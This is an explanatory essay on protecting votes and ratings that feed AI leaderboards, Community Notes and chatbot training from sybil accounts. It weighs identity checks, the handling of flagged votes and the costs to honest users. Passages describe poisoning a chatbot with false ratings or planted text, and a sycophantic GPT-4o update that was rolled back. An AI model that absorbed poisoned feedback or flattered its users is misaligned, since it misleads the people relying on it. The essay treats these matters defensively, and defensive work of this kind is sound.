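The most demanding common check compares a photograph of a passport or driving licence with a live image of the applicant's face. The applicant may have to turn their head to show that the camera isn't pointing at a picture.

Forgers can still get past document checks. In 2024 a 404 Media reporter passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with an image of a fake British passport from a website that charged $15. Generated video poses a similar threat to face checks, but the companies that sell these checks publish few comparable figures on how often such attacks succeed.

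Many attackers don't need to fool the check because they can buy an account that has already passed it. *SecuritySnack*, from the security vendor DomainTools, found a wholesale shop advertising TikTok accounts that had completed China's real-name registration. As with the trade in Outlier accounts, some sellers may be scammers.

The data are also dangerous to keep. Discord disclosed in October 2025 that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a customer support contractor. Reddit's age checks in the UK handle the data more carefully. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Reddit Implements Mandatory ID Verification for UK Users Under Online Safety Act*, the verification company Persona keeps the images for at most seven days, and Reddit keeps only the result and the birthdate.

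Deleting the identity document after a week suits an age check but works poorly for finding duplicates, because one person could then use the same document to open a second account. To prevent that, somebody has to keep a record that lets them recognise the same document or face again. With a personhood credential, the issuer keeps that record instead of the site where the person votes.

### The price of a surviving account

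An operator can compare checks by what they add to the cost of an attack. Suppose the attacker pays c for an account. The site flags it with probability q, and attempting the check then costs k and succeeds with probability s. The average account costs c + qk. It survives if the site doesn't flag it, or if the site flags it and it passes, so its chance of surviving is (1 − q) + qs, which equals 1 − q(1 − s). Dividing the cost by that chance gives:

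cost per surviving account = (c + qk) / (1 − q(1 − s))

The $3.50 per account in the leaderboard example is the cost when every attempt succeeds. In the table below, an account costs ten cents. The CAPTCHA row uses the results of Sivakorn and Gottlieb, and the phone row uses the average US price and a 90% success rate. The strong check is an invented example that costs $10 to attempt and lets 30% of sybil accounts through.

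| The attacker's response to a flag | Site flags 20% of the attacker's accounts | Site flags 80% | Site checks everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a CAPTCHA (k = $0, s = 92.6%) | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Rent a US phone number (k = $0.26, s = 90%) | $0.16 | $0.33 | $0.40 |
| Attempt the strong check (k = $10, s = 30%) | $2.44 | $18.41 | $33.67 |
| Abandon the flagged account and buy another | $0.13 | $0.50 | Impossible |

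The CAPTCHA adds at most a cent. The strong check appears to make accounts 184 times as expensive when the site flags 80% of them, but no sensible attacker would pay $18.41. Abandoning every flagged account and using only the ones that escape costs c / (1 − q), or 50 cents. Attempting the check is worthwhile only if:

k / s < c / (1 − q)

For the strong check, the left side is $33.33 and the right side is $0.50. The 2,060 accounts in the leaderboard example would cost $206 with no checks, $1,030 if only flagged accounts face the strong check, and about $69,400 if everybody does.

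So a strong check adds far more to a selective scheme when accounts are expensive to replace than when they are cheap and some escape the detector. A Community Notes account with six months of phone service and 100 earlier ratings costs about $23. If X flagged 80% of an attacker's accounts, abandoning the flagged ones would raise the cost of each surviving account to $115. Attempting the strong check would be cheaper, at about $70 per surviving account, but that is still three times the original cost. An operator that wants to use strong checks selectively should first make accounts take time to earn influence.

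The formula also treats k as constant, but for a uniqueness check k rises with the number of passes an attacker needs. An attacker can easily pass once with their own credential, but needs a friend's help to pass a second time and an organisation to pass 200 times. The check therefore seriously hinders an attack that needs 2,060 accounts, but not one that needs only a single account, such as the attack in which 100 false ratings were enough to change what a small chatbot said.

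### Reddit's selective check

Reddit uses anomaly-triggered verification on a large scale. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year for Reddit's posts, and chatbots quote them, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). A vote that raises a post's ranking can therefore affect what a chatbot tells people.

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask some accounts to confirm that a human was behind them. PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of the policy. Reddit already removed about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, and it was introducing an "[App]" label for automated accounts that follow its rules. The new check is for other accounts that seem automated but are not clearly harmful. One sign of automation is how quickly an account writes or posts. Huffman said checks would be rare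 and would not apply to most users. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

Reddit's first checks use passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, and the company was considering World ID. Government documents are a last resort for places where the law requires them, such as the UK and Australia. Huffman called them the least secure and least private option. Reddit prefers outside services that keep users' real identities separate from their usernames. In a statement in Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Huffman promised that Reddit would not learn the identity and the outside service would not learn the username.

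Passkeys are a reasonable match for the policy, which is about automation. They aren't meant to stop one person from running many accounts, and PPC Land notes that they provide no proof of individuality. Someone who logs in to 20 accounts by hand and upvotes the same post may never look automated, and would pass the check anyway. Reddit also allows people to post AI-written text, so passing the check doesn't establish who or what wrote a comment.

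Users objected mainly to the risk of mistakes. One said she lost her Instagram account after a false flag and couldn't recover it even with videos of herself. Others feared that people would report their opponents as bots to trigger a check, since Reddit said it would use such reports as evidence. Several said they would leave if Reddit required identity documents. One Slashdot commenter was already locked out of a car-rental account for failing its CAPTCHAs.

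Reddit doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it has checked, how many passed or how many were honest. CX Today reports that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% from January to March 2026, but the check began only in the last week of that period, so it can't explain the fall.

Critics have since made the opposite complaint, that Reddit checks too few accounts. In November, Novaknown complained that Reddit checks only the accounts it already suspects, and that upvotes still sold for about two cents each. It estimated that 40 cents' worth of upvotes was enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The two-cent figure is an advertised price, the 40-cent figure is a rough estimate, and nobody seems to have tested whether the votes survive Reddit's filters. But if the price is real, the checks have not made accounts scarce enough to raise it much.

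In late October Huffman also announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) quotes him as saying the site needs personalisation to work, and Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) adds that he wants to curb scraping and automated traffic. Logins will give Reddit more activity to analyse for each reader, but they won't show that two accounts belong to different people.

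### From light checks to heavy ones

A voting site could arrange its checks in this order:

1. If an account seems automated, ask for a passkey, or a CAPTCHA where the device has no passkey. Most honest people can finish in under a minute and reveal almost nothing.
2. If it is also new, ask for a login from an older account elsewhere.
3. If it has enough votes to matter and still looks suspicious, ask for a code from a phone number and refuse virtual numbers.
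4. If a group of accounts seems to belong to one person, ask each of them for a personhood credential, and look for repeated pseudonyms.
5. Keep documents and live faces for people with unusual power over the system, such as paid writers of training examples, and for those who prefer them to a personhood credential.

Google's system starts with the strongest check that the account's real owner should be able to pass, and someone who fails can't choose a weaker one. A site that depends on volunteers has good reason to start with a weaker check, but it should also prevent people who fail from choosing an easier one. If a suspected group can choose between a personhood credential and a phone code, the attacker will choose the phone code, and passing the check costs only 26 cents. Honest people who can't use one method need another that proves the same thing.

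The site shouldn't always work through the list of checks from weakest to strongest. If it suspects that forty accounts belong to one person and asks each for a passkey, all forty will pass and that person will learn which accounts are under suspicion. It would do better to ask for proof of uniqueness immediately. If too few of its honest voters could provide that, it would do better to ask for nothing and decide how to treat the votes using the evidence it already has.

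## Deciding what happens to flagged votes

While an account's check is pending, the site can count its votes, hold them back or count them at a reduced weight. It has to choose again once the person passes the check, fails it or ignores it.

### One small ranking under each choice

In this invented example, models A and B were compared in 1,100 battles. Unflagged accounts cast 1,000 of the votes, 515 for A and 485 for B. Flagged accounts cast the other 100, 15 for A and 85 for B. Sybil accounts may have cast 70 of the flagged votes, all for B, while honest people split the other 30 evenly. All 100 could also have come from honest people, such as a class of Hungarian students who share a network and prefer B's Hungarian.

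A third of the honest voters ignore the site's request for a check, about the same share that gave up on Google's phone check. Of the 70 sybil votes, 21 come from accounts that pass the check, 14 from accounts that fail it and 35 from accounts that never reply.

| Treatment of the flagged votes | Leader if 70 are false | Leader if all are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result (honest votes only) | A by 30 | B by 40 |
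| While pending: count them | B by 40 | B by 40 |
| While pending: count them at half weight | B by 5 | B by 5 |
| While pending: hold them | A by 30 | A by 30 |
| Afterwards: count only accounts that passed | A by 9 | B by 17 |
| Afterwards: discard only accounts that failed | B by 26 | B by 40 |
| Afterwards: discard every flagged vote | A by 30 | A by 30 |

Before the check, the site's operators can't tell which explanation is right, so each way of treating pending votes produces the wrong leader in one of the two cases. Counting only votes from accounts that passed the check produces the right leader in both cases but understates the lead.

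Giving the flagged votes half weight is a weak compromise here. A leads by 30 without them, but they favour B by 70, so any weight above 43% still puts B ahead. An attacker can also cancel a half weight by casting twice as many votes. Because the flagged votes could reverse the result, it is more honest to hold them and mark the order as undecided. If A led by 200 without them, the site could publish the order at once.

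Ignoring a verification request is poor evidence of fraud. Suppose 70 of 100 flagged votes are false, and 45 of the 100 belong to people who never replied. If 35 of those 45 are false, the rate is 78%, only slightly higher than the 70% for all flagged votes. The site should therefore hold these votes instead of deleting them, and count them if the person later passes the check.

### What a later correction can repair

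A leaderboard site can correct most mistakes if it stores every vote with its status, because it can then recalculate the ranking whenever a check ends. Recalculating doesn't undo what people did in the meantime because of the wrong ranking.

On Community Notes, a recalculation can hide a false note but can't reach the people who have already read it. But holding ratings back can delay accurate notes, and research cited in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* found that notes often appear too late to catch a post while it is spreading. If half of a post's readers see it within six hours and the platform freezes the note for a day while it checks some raters, the correction misses more than half of its audience. The platform would do better to leave out the suspicious ratings and score the note immediately on the rest. This works only if enough ratings remain, and many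 waiting notes have very few.

A chatbot developer has the most to gain from holding feedback, because deleting a rating from the log doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. It also has the least to lose, since in the earlier example with ten million accounts, leaving out the ratings of every flagged account would remove only about a thousandth of its honest feedback. For common subjects, it could skip the identity check and train without the flagged ratings. On a rare subject or in a language with few speakers, those ratings might be most of what it has, so a check is easier to justify.

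The developer could also hold every rating, suspicious or not, for eight weeks before training on it. Without a fixed wait, a rating cast the day before training gets only one day of scrutiny, while Amazon took more than 53 days each for half of the deletions described earlier. The wait would give late ratings the same scrutiny as early ones, but the AI would be trained on older opinions.

If false ratings get into a model, the surest remedy is to go back to a version from before the attack and retrain without them. When OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it also lost whatever the update had improved. If each update builds on the last, a developer that discovers the attack three updates later has to repeat three rounds of training.

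Cheaper remedies are less certain to work. Continued training on clean data works slowly, at least against the planted text that Souly and colleagues studied. Machine unlearning, a family of methods that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples, avoids full retraining, but the developer then has to show that it worked, which is difficult. The false claim about wags appeared mainly in answers to two-choice questions, so a developer who tested only open-ended questions could have concluded that nothing was wrong. All of these remedies except a complete return to the old version also require the developer to know which ratings, or at least which subject, the attacker chose.

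### Making new accounts earn their influence

Another approach is to give every new account so little influence that its votes can't do serious damage, then increase that influence as the account proves useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises one such method, the influence limiter, which has a mathematical guarantee.

The method follows each rater's effect on the recommendations made to one person, the target. When a rater scores a film, the system records how far this moves its prediction of the target's opinion. If the target later rates the film, the system can calculate whether the rater made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the rater's effect on the next film:

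largest possible damage ≤ improvement so far + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, c is the total damage it will tolerate, and improvement so far is the rater's net contribution to accuracy. An account with no history can do at most c/n damage. It can do further damage only after doing an equal amount of good, so its net damage never exceeds c/n, and the total for n accounts never exceeds c.

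This guarantee doesn't depend on how many of the other raters are honest, because the system judges everyone against the target's own later rating. This is an advantage over X's filter for unreliable raters, which a large enough attack can disable.

The guarantee holds only up to the number of fake accounts the operator has planned for. Resnick and Sami proved that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number. A well-informed newcomer and a random guesser look alike until each has rated many items, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the newcomer's, and to withstand unlimited guessers it would have to ignore everyone.

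The honest information lost for each rater grows with log(n/c). Suppose a good rater's allowance can at most double with each item, and full influence requires an allowance of 1. With c = 1 and n = 100, a newcomer starts at 0.01 and needs at least seven items to reach full influence. With n = 10,000, the newcomer starts at 0.0001 and needs at least 14. Protecting against 100 times as many fake accounts therefore only doubles the minimum wait.

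Even seven items is too many for a leaderboard like Arena, where the average user casts only a few votes, so most honest visitors would never reach full influence. An identity check could help because it makes accounts more expensive, which lowers the n the operator has to plan for. The site could give a larger starting allowance to accounts that pass the check.

A bigger obstacle is that AI feedback rarely has anything like the target's later rating to show which of two chatbot answers was better. The guarantee also limits net damage across all items, not damage to any single one. That is reasonable for film recommendations, where one bad suggestion wastes an evening, but an account could build up influence with sensible ratings of recipes and use it to promote one false claim about a company. The bound also leaves out indirect harm, such as when a rating distorts predictions made after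 later ratings arrive.

### Weighting raters on Community Notes

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, published in April 2026, replaces the later rating with an estimate drawn from all the ratings. It adds one number per rater, ρ_u, to the standard formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

The standard formula is the special case in which every ρ_u equals 1. The software raises a rater's ρ_u if their scores, after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, tend to rise and fall with the notes' estimated quality, and lowers it if they don't.

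Suppose ten raters find a note helpful and four hostile accounts mark it not helpful. As in the earlier example, a helpful rating is 0.66 above the prediction and a hostile one is 0.34 below it. With equal weights, and ignoring viewpoints and penalties, the note's intercept is (10 × 0.66 − 4 × 0.34) / 14 = 0.37, just below the 0.40 required for it to appear. If each hostile account has a ρ_u of 0.5, the intercept is (10 × 0.66 − 4 × 0.5 × 0.34) / (10 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.54, and the note appears.

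The paper rejects the simpler idea of trusting raters whose behaviour is easy to predict. A strict partisan is very predictable, and so is somebody who marks every note helpful. In real data, weighting raters by predictability gave the most influence to people with the most extreme viewpoints.

The researchers fitted their model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters' influence barely changed, with a median weight of 1.01, but the lowest 1% had weights of 0.48 or less. The researchers then simulated bad raters by replacing the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with partisan, random or constant "helpful" votes. The simulated bad raters received average weights between 0.46 and 0.63, while honest raters averaged 1.00 or more.

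Coordinated suppression was harder to resist. The researchers formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters with similar viewpoints and had each group mark down an equal number of good notes from the other side.

| Raters per group | Reduction in the mean squared shift of the targeted notes' scores | Equivalent reduction in a typical shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 39% | 22% |
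| 80 | 31% | 17% |

The paper reports the figures in the middle column. Squaring exaggerates the benefit, so the last column takes the square root to show how much less a typical score moved. That reduction was a fifth at best, so the attack still did most of its damage.

The likely reason is that these attackers had good records. Each had rated at least 50 notes normally before joining the attack, and the weight depends on a rater's whole history. The researchers suggest giving recent behaviour more weight. They also acknowledge that a large enough group can shift the quality estimates used to judge everybody.

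New accounts start with a weight of about 1, so a fresh sybil account has full influence until its record lowers its weight. The researchers mention starting everyone near zero instead, which would resist manipulation better but slow down new notes. As a compromise, the site could use a suspicion score to start ordinary newcomers at 1 and flagged ones near zero, then raise the flagged ones when they pass a check.

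The method also helps when a note needs a quick decision, because it reached the same accuracy as the standard formula with 26–40% fewer ratings. That test compared each model with its own later estimates, so it could have missed a persistent error. But in a separate simulation where the researchers knew the true quality of every note, the new method was also more accurate, and its advantage grew with the share of bad raters.

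### When removal leaves nothing to count

Removing suspicious votes works only if enough others remain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard that lets AI agents register on public blockchains and receive ratings there, so that an agent can check an unfamiliar agent's reputation before paying it. Using data from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, they found that removing suspicious ratings often left none.

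The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, then removed all the flagged ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median affected agent's score fell 11 points on Ethereum but rose about nine on BNB Smart Chain, where the flagged ratings had been pulling scores down.

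A shared source of money isn't proof of a sybil attack, since one company could fund accounts for many separate people. But Xiong and colleagues also found that the largest groups of accounts moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated. The median cost of faking a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account to do it.

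The system has no operator who could ask a reviewer for an identity check, so anyone reading the ratings can only count, discount or discard them. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the combined influence of accounts that share a funder. A site could do the same with any suspicious group, for example by counting it as one voter until its members pass a check. In the ranking of A and B, this would have almost the same effect as holding the votes. For an agent with no other ratings, it would preserve a little information, but the site should make clear how little, and "Not enough ratings" would be a more accurate label than a score based on one voter.

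### How Steam and IMDb respond to surges

Review sites often face surges of votes from a mix of honest and hostile people. When the games shop Steam judges a surge to be off-topic, it removes the whole period from the game's score. According to the 2019 announcement by Steam's owner, Valve, quoted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, a tool detects unusual review activity on any game but doesn't identify the cause. Staff then investigate and decide whether the complaints are relevant to whether future buyers would enjoy the game.

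If staff judge the surge off-topic, every review from that period stops counting toward the score, including honest ones, as GamingOnLinux's *Valve making steps to address off-topic review bombs on Steam* (2019) points out. The reviews stay readable, and users can choose to see the score with them included. Valve's developer guide, *User Reviews*, still describes this policy and adds that the site labels the period for customers. A single off-topic review outside a surge still counts.

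This approach spares Steam from judging each reviewer. An established game that receives 100 reviews every week loses only about 2% of a year's reviews when Steam drops one week, but a chatbot that joined a leaderboard last week would lose all its votes under the same rule. An attacker could exploit the rule by starting an obvious surge during a rival's best week, so that the site throws out the rival's honest votes too.

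Much also depends on what the staff count as off-topic. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*, Valve treats complaints about copy protection and changes to licence terms as off-topic. Yet Valve's guide describes reviews based on a developer's business practices as valid feedback.

The film site IMDb keeps every vote but changes the weights. In a forum reply to AGH123, IMDb staff explained that the published breakdown shows all votes unaltered, but that IMDb adjusts the main rating to counter attempts to skew it. When hostile voters targeted Disney's remake of *The Little Mermaid* in 2023, Baker-Whitelaw reported in the Daily Dot that IMDb displayed a rating of 7.0 and a notice about unusual activity, while the unweighted average was 4.7.

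IMDb would have had to ignore about 38% of the votes to raise the rating from 4.7 to 7.0, assuming that all the hostile votes were one star and everyone else's averaged 7.0. Readers can see the size of the change but can't check whether it was right, because IMDb doesn't disclose its method.

Extreme votes alone would be a poor trigger for such a correction. *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score* found unusually heavy one-star or ten-star voting on more than 10% of films. But some of the largest spikes in ten-star votes were for *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Dark Knight*, which many people sincerely love.

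An AI leaderboard could combine the best parts of the two approaches. It could hold the votes from a surge, as Steam does, but only those from accounts with other warning signs. It could also publish the score with and without those votes, as IMDb does, so that readers can see how much the score depends on the leaderboard's judgement.

### Whether to tell people

A site that asks an account's owner for an identity check reveals that it suspects the account. It can instead discount votes without telling the owner.

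Attackers learn less when a site doesn't tell users that it has flagged them. If a site tells someone with forty accounts that it has flagged ten of them, the attacker can compare those ten with the other thirty and work out what gave them away. An attacker who isn't told may keep paying for votes that don't count.

But silence also means that honest people can't correct a mistake, and the site doesn't learn that it made one. An IMDb user posting as VaDirector, who was unhappy with a film's weighted score, tried removing high votes from the public figures and still couldn't reproduce the score. "If we knew what you penalized, we would not do that," the user wrote. The difficulty with publishing the rules is that an attacker could make the same promise falsely.

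Secrecy also protects less than it appears to. An attacker can cast a batch of votes and see whether the public score moves. On Community Notes, where X publishes the code and the ratings, an attacker can calculate what the score should have been. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) compares reputation systems that rely on secret algorithms to cryptography before the modern era, when designers combined improvised techniques with little formal understanding of their security.

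Whether to tell people that their votes have been discarded should depend on what an honest person would lose. If a developer leaves someone's thumbs-up out of a training run, that person loses almost nothing, so it is reasonable not to tell them. Silence also works best in this case because there is no public score an attacker can watch to see whether their votes count. Someone whose leaderboard votes or note ratings no longer count may spend months contributing for nothing, so they should be told and be able to appeal.

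The site can tell people that their votes are on hold and how to release them without revealing which device, network or voting pattern caused the flag. It can also send these notices in weekly batches, so that an attacker can't connect a flag with a particular vote. A weekly delay would suit a leaderboard better than Community Notes, where a rater who learns of a hold a week later has probably missed the chance to affect the note while people are still reading the post.

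## Limiting the harm to honest contributors

Many of the honest contributors a detector wrongly flags differ from the typical user in how they connect, how often they vote or what they like. If they leave when asked to complete a verification check, the operator loses their opinions as well as their goodwill.

### Whom detectors flag by mistake

Shared network addresses cause many false alarms. Internet providers that have run short of addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one, usually without the customers knowing. Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* studied this practice at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites. On average, bots made 7% of the requests from shared addresses and 13.1% of those from other addresses, yet websites limited the shared addresses three times as often. The practice is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia,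 because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago.

The voter test in *Chatbot Arena* could make the same mistake, since it keeps one running total per network address, whether one person cast twenty votes there or twenty students cast one each. A site can avoid this by first identifying the addresses that many people share, then counting votes from those addresses by account and device. Giotsas and Fayed built a classifier that identifies shared addresses with 98% accuracy.

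People who use a VPN, a service that hides their address behind its own, choose to share an address with other users, and attackers use the same services. Browsers that conceal details of a user's device can also look suspicious. Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* explains that Firefox can record how often its users meet CAPTCHAs, so that Mozilla can tell whether a new privacy feature causes more of them. A site shouldn't check people only because they use a VPN, though it could reasonably look for other signs.

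Newcomers have no good record to offset a bad first impression. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) reproduces a spam-filter log entry that Reddit accidentally showed to a moderator in 2021. The filter had removed a comment by an "unproved user" whose account was about an hour and a half old. A site that collects votes can often avoid checking newcomers by giving their first few votes little weight.

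Very active contributors trigger speed and volume tests, and repeated testing adds to their false alarms. The operator can choose a statistical test that accounts for repeated testing. It can also exempt an account from further checks for some months after it passes one, unless the account's behaviour changes sharply, as it might if the owner had sold it.

People who use assistive software can look like bots. Someone who uses a screen reader may never move a mouse, and someone who dictates may enter a long comment all at once. There seem to be no published figures on how often detectors flag these users. A site can ignore mouse movement when a person navigates by keyboard, remove time limits, and offer a check without a puzzle. Older people also need more time. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) found that solving times rose by an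 average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old.

Tests for unusual ratings are bound to flag people with minority tastes. In the earlier film example, Dan, an honest rater, looked more suspicious than the fake account. A fairer test would compare him with people who like the same kinds of film. The site should also look for a different kind of evidence, such as a device shared by many accounts, before it asks for verification.

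### How many people leave

In a study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people (30%) who started a paid task with ten CAPTCHAs left before finishing. People who met the puzzles while filling in sign-up forms were 120% more likely to leave than those who had knowingly signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Nearly half of those who left the sign-up version did so before solving the first puzzle, so one puzzle, or the form around it, was enough to make many people leave. Doubling the pay halved the share of people who left that version, so a site that doesn't pay its voters may lose more of them.

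Phone checks lose people too, including 34% of those on an unfamiliar device in Google's experiment. Even asking for a number, without sending a code, can put people off. NextAfter's *How adding a phone number field to an acquisition form impacts conversion* describes a 2017 test in which adding the field to the sign-up form for a charity's online course cut completions from 99.6% to 62.9%. Some people who stay give a false number, as several participants did in Baymard's usability tests of shopping sites.

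People abandon forms for many reasons. Wikimedia Foundation's *Establish baselines for account creation behaviour* reports that in January 2026 about 80% of people who started to create an account on its wikis didn't finish. The rate was almost the same on eight wikis with a new CAPTCHA as on the others, which kept the old one. But the wikis differ in other ways, and the data couldn't show at which step people left. To measure a check's effect, an operator needs to compare similar people with and without it.

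### What wikis lost by requiring accounts

*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) offers a better comparison. It covers 136 wikis on the hosting site Wikia that had let anyone edit and then suddenly began to require an account. Hill and Shaw compared each wiki with itself over the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for its existing trend. They counted an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely. For a stricter measure of good work, they multiplied the number of words in each edit by the number of later versions of the page, up to seven, in which those words survived.

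| Weekly activity in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Surviving words × later versions | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |
| Accounts contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement stopped most vandalism, but the typical wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it prevented (208 versus 34 a week). The rise in new accounts is less certain because it came mostly from a few large wikis.

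People who already had accounts also contributed less, although nothing had changed for them. Their kept edits fell by about 37%. Hill and Shaw suggest that contributions from unregistered visitors prompt regular members to do more, even when those contributions are poor.

The wikis chose to make the change and there was no separate control group, so Hill and Shaw don't claim that other wikis would lose as much. The effect also varied, and good edits rose on 50 of the 136 wikis. But other studies also found that people contribute less when they are asked or required to register. Hill and Shaw cite one in which a citizen-science site received over 60% more classifications when it didn't require accounts. Classifying pictures is much more like rating chatbot answers than writing a wiki is. *Research:Value of IP Editing*, a summary of research on unregistered editing, describes an experiment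 in which asking people to register, without requiring it, cut overall productivity by 25%. Making it clearer that they could continue without an account reduced the loss to 15%.

The benefit might be smaller for AI feedback than it was for the wikis. Requiring an account deters a bored vandal, but someone planning a sybil attack already expects to open accounts. But a false rating can do more lasting damage than vandalism, which anyone can undo in seconds, and Hill and Shaw accept that requiring accounts could be worthwhile if each bad contribution were extremely harmful.

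### When only a few people see the check

A selective check limits these losses mainly by reaching fewer people. If a site flags 2% of its honest contributors and 34% of those flagged leave, it loses about 0.7% of its honest contributors. The indirect loss among existing members probably matters little on a leaderboard, where voters don't see each other's votes, but it could matter on Community Notes, where people respond to notes others wrote.

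For each person who sees it, though, a rare check may be harder to accept than a routine one, because it interrupts voting unexpectedly, implies an accusation, and is unfamiliar. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of Google's reCAPTCHA, found that people took 35% longer to complete its checkbox on the first attempt than on the tenth. But someone with hundreds of votes may be more willing to make the effort than a first-time visitor, so the abandonment rate could be higher or lower than for routine checks.

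Wikimedia has been testing a suspicion-based CAPTCHA for people who edit its wikis. According to Wikimedia Foundation's *[SPIKE] Review hCaptcha measurement plan*, the software shows a visible puzzle in about 0.1% of sessions. The plan was to run it silently on the English and French Wikipedias for a week, then turn on the puzzles and compare how many edits other users undid. The staff also planned to count the people who saw a puzzle and didn't finish it.

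The plan could also shut out people who never see a puzzle. About 0.6% of the relevant sessions ran without JavaScript, which the software needs. Blocking all of them would turn away six times as many people as the software challenged. A Wikimedia Foundation task list from April 2026 includes a similar fault, in which the CAPTCHA didn't load on iPhones running the old iOS 12 system, so their owners couldn't create an account. An operator that counts only failed puzzles would miss both groups.

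### How uneven losses change the result

A small overall loss can still distort a ranking if it falls mainly on one group. Suppose a leaderboard has 10,000 honest raters, and the detector flags 1,000 of them, who belong to one group, five times as often as the others. Half of those who face a check leave, and everyone who remains casts one vote between models A and B. The group prefers B by 80% to 20%, while the others prefer A by 53% to 47%.

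If w is the group's original share, a the share of checked people who leave, and f₁ and f₂ the flag rates for the group and for everyone else, then:

group's new share = w(1 − af₁) / (w(1 − af₁) + (1 − w)(1 − af₂))

| Checks | Group members left | Others left | Group's share | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10.0% | B by 60 |
| One round, flagging 10% of the group and 2% of others | 950 | 8,910 | 9.6% | B by 35 |
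| One round, flagging 50% and 10% | 750 | 8,550 | 8.1% | A by 63 |
| Twelve rounds at 10% and 2% | 540 | 7,978 | 6.3% | A by 154 |
| Twelve rounds at 10% and 2%, sparing anyone who has passed | 641 | 8,031 | 7.4% | A by 97 |

B's share of the vote is 47% plus 0.33 times the group's share of raters, so A takes the lead once the group falls below about 9.1% of raters. With the stricter threshold, the site loses only 140 people in one round, and B stays ahead. Repeating the round every month for a year puts A ahead, even if the site never rechecks anyone who has passed. The site has no sybil accounts in this example, so the defence alone causes the wrong model to rank first.

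The operator could correct for the loss by counting each remaining group member's vote about 1.6 times. This works only if the people who stayed vote like those who left, and it gives extra influence to any sybil account that joins the group. Fleisig and colleagues proposed giving each type of prompt a fixed weight as a defence against strategic prompting. This would have a similar effect where the group uses its own language.

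If A and B were two styles of answer instead of two models, the same loss of ratings could reverse which style a reward model scores higher. The two scores would be close, so the effect on most answers would probably be small. The harm is greater on subjects where the group supplies most of the ratings. If its members gave nearly all the feedback in Hungarian, twelve rounds of checks would remove 46% of it, leaving the model less to learn from and fewer honest ratings to offset a false one.

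Community Notes is also sensitive to losing a few raters, because a note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. If a note has five from one side and two of those raters leave, it stays hidden no matter how many raters on the other side find it helpful.

### What the operator learns about people

Detection requires data about everyone, including the great majority who never face a check. The Reddit log entry that lyra reproduces lists the commenter's internet provider, email provider, browser, preferred languages and a technical fingerprint of the connection, along with the account's age and the reports against it. A chatbot developer may also compare prompts, which can mention an illness or a dispute at work. The analysis is meant to find accounts that belong to the same person, so it can also link someone's work account to a private one they had good reason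 to keep separate.

The personal information a check collects ranges from almost nothing with a passkey to a legal name with an identity document, and an operator can't always choose the less intrusive option. According to a post quoted by Slashdot, Reddit expects that age-verification rules in some US states, as well as in the UK and Australia, may require government documents.

It is hard to decide how long to keep the data. If attackers let accounts age for six months before using them, a site that deletes sign-up records after three months will lose the evidence that links them. Honest contributors need some records too, because nobody can judge an appeal after the site has deleted the reason for the flag. The site doesn't need to keep the documents and face images, though. Help Net Security reports that Reddit is prioritizing methods that don't require long-term storage of identity data.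 An operator could keep only the result and date of a check, delete the detailed logs once the votes are final and the time for appeals has passed, and keep a coarse record of each sign-up for a little longer.

Scrambling stored phone numbers with a standard hash function protects them less than it seems to. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so anyone who steals the list can scramble them all and look for matches. The site should also use a secret key and store it separately from the list.

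The danger is greatest for people who rate under repressive governments. Marking a correction to a minister's post as helpful is a political act, and where the law ties each SIM card to an identity document, a phone number identifies the rater. The text message with the code also passes through a local phone company, which can see that the customer is verifying an account even if the site stores nothing. Governments can also block logins. The Signpost (2026) reported in March that Indonesia's government had done this to Wikimedia's sites.

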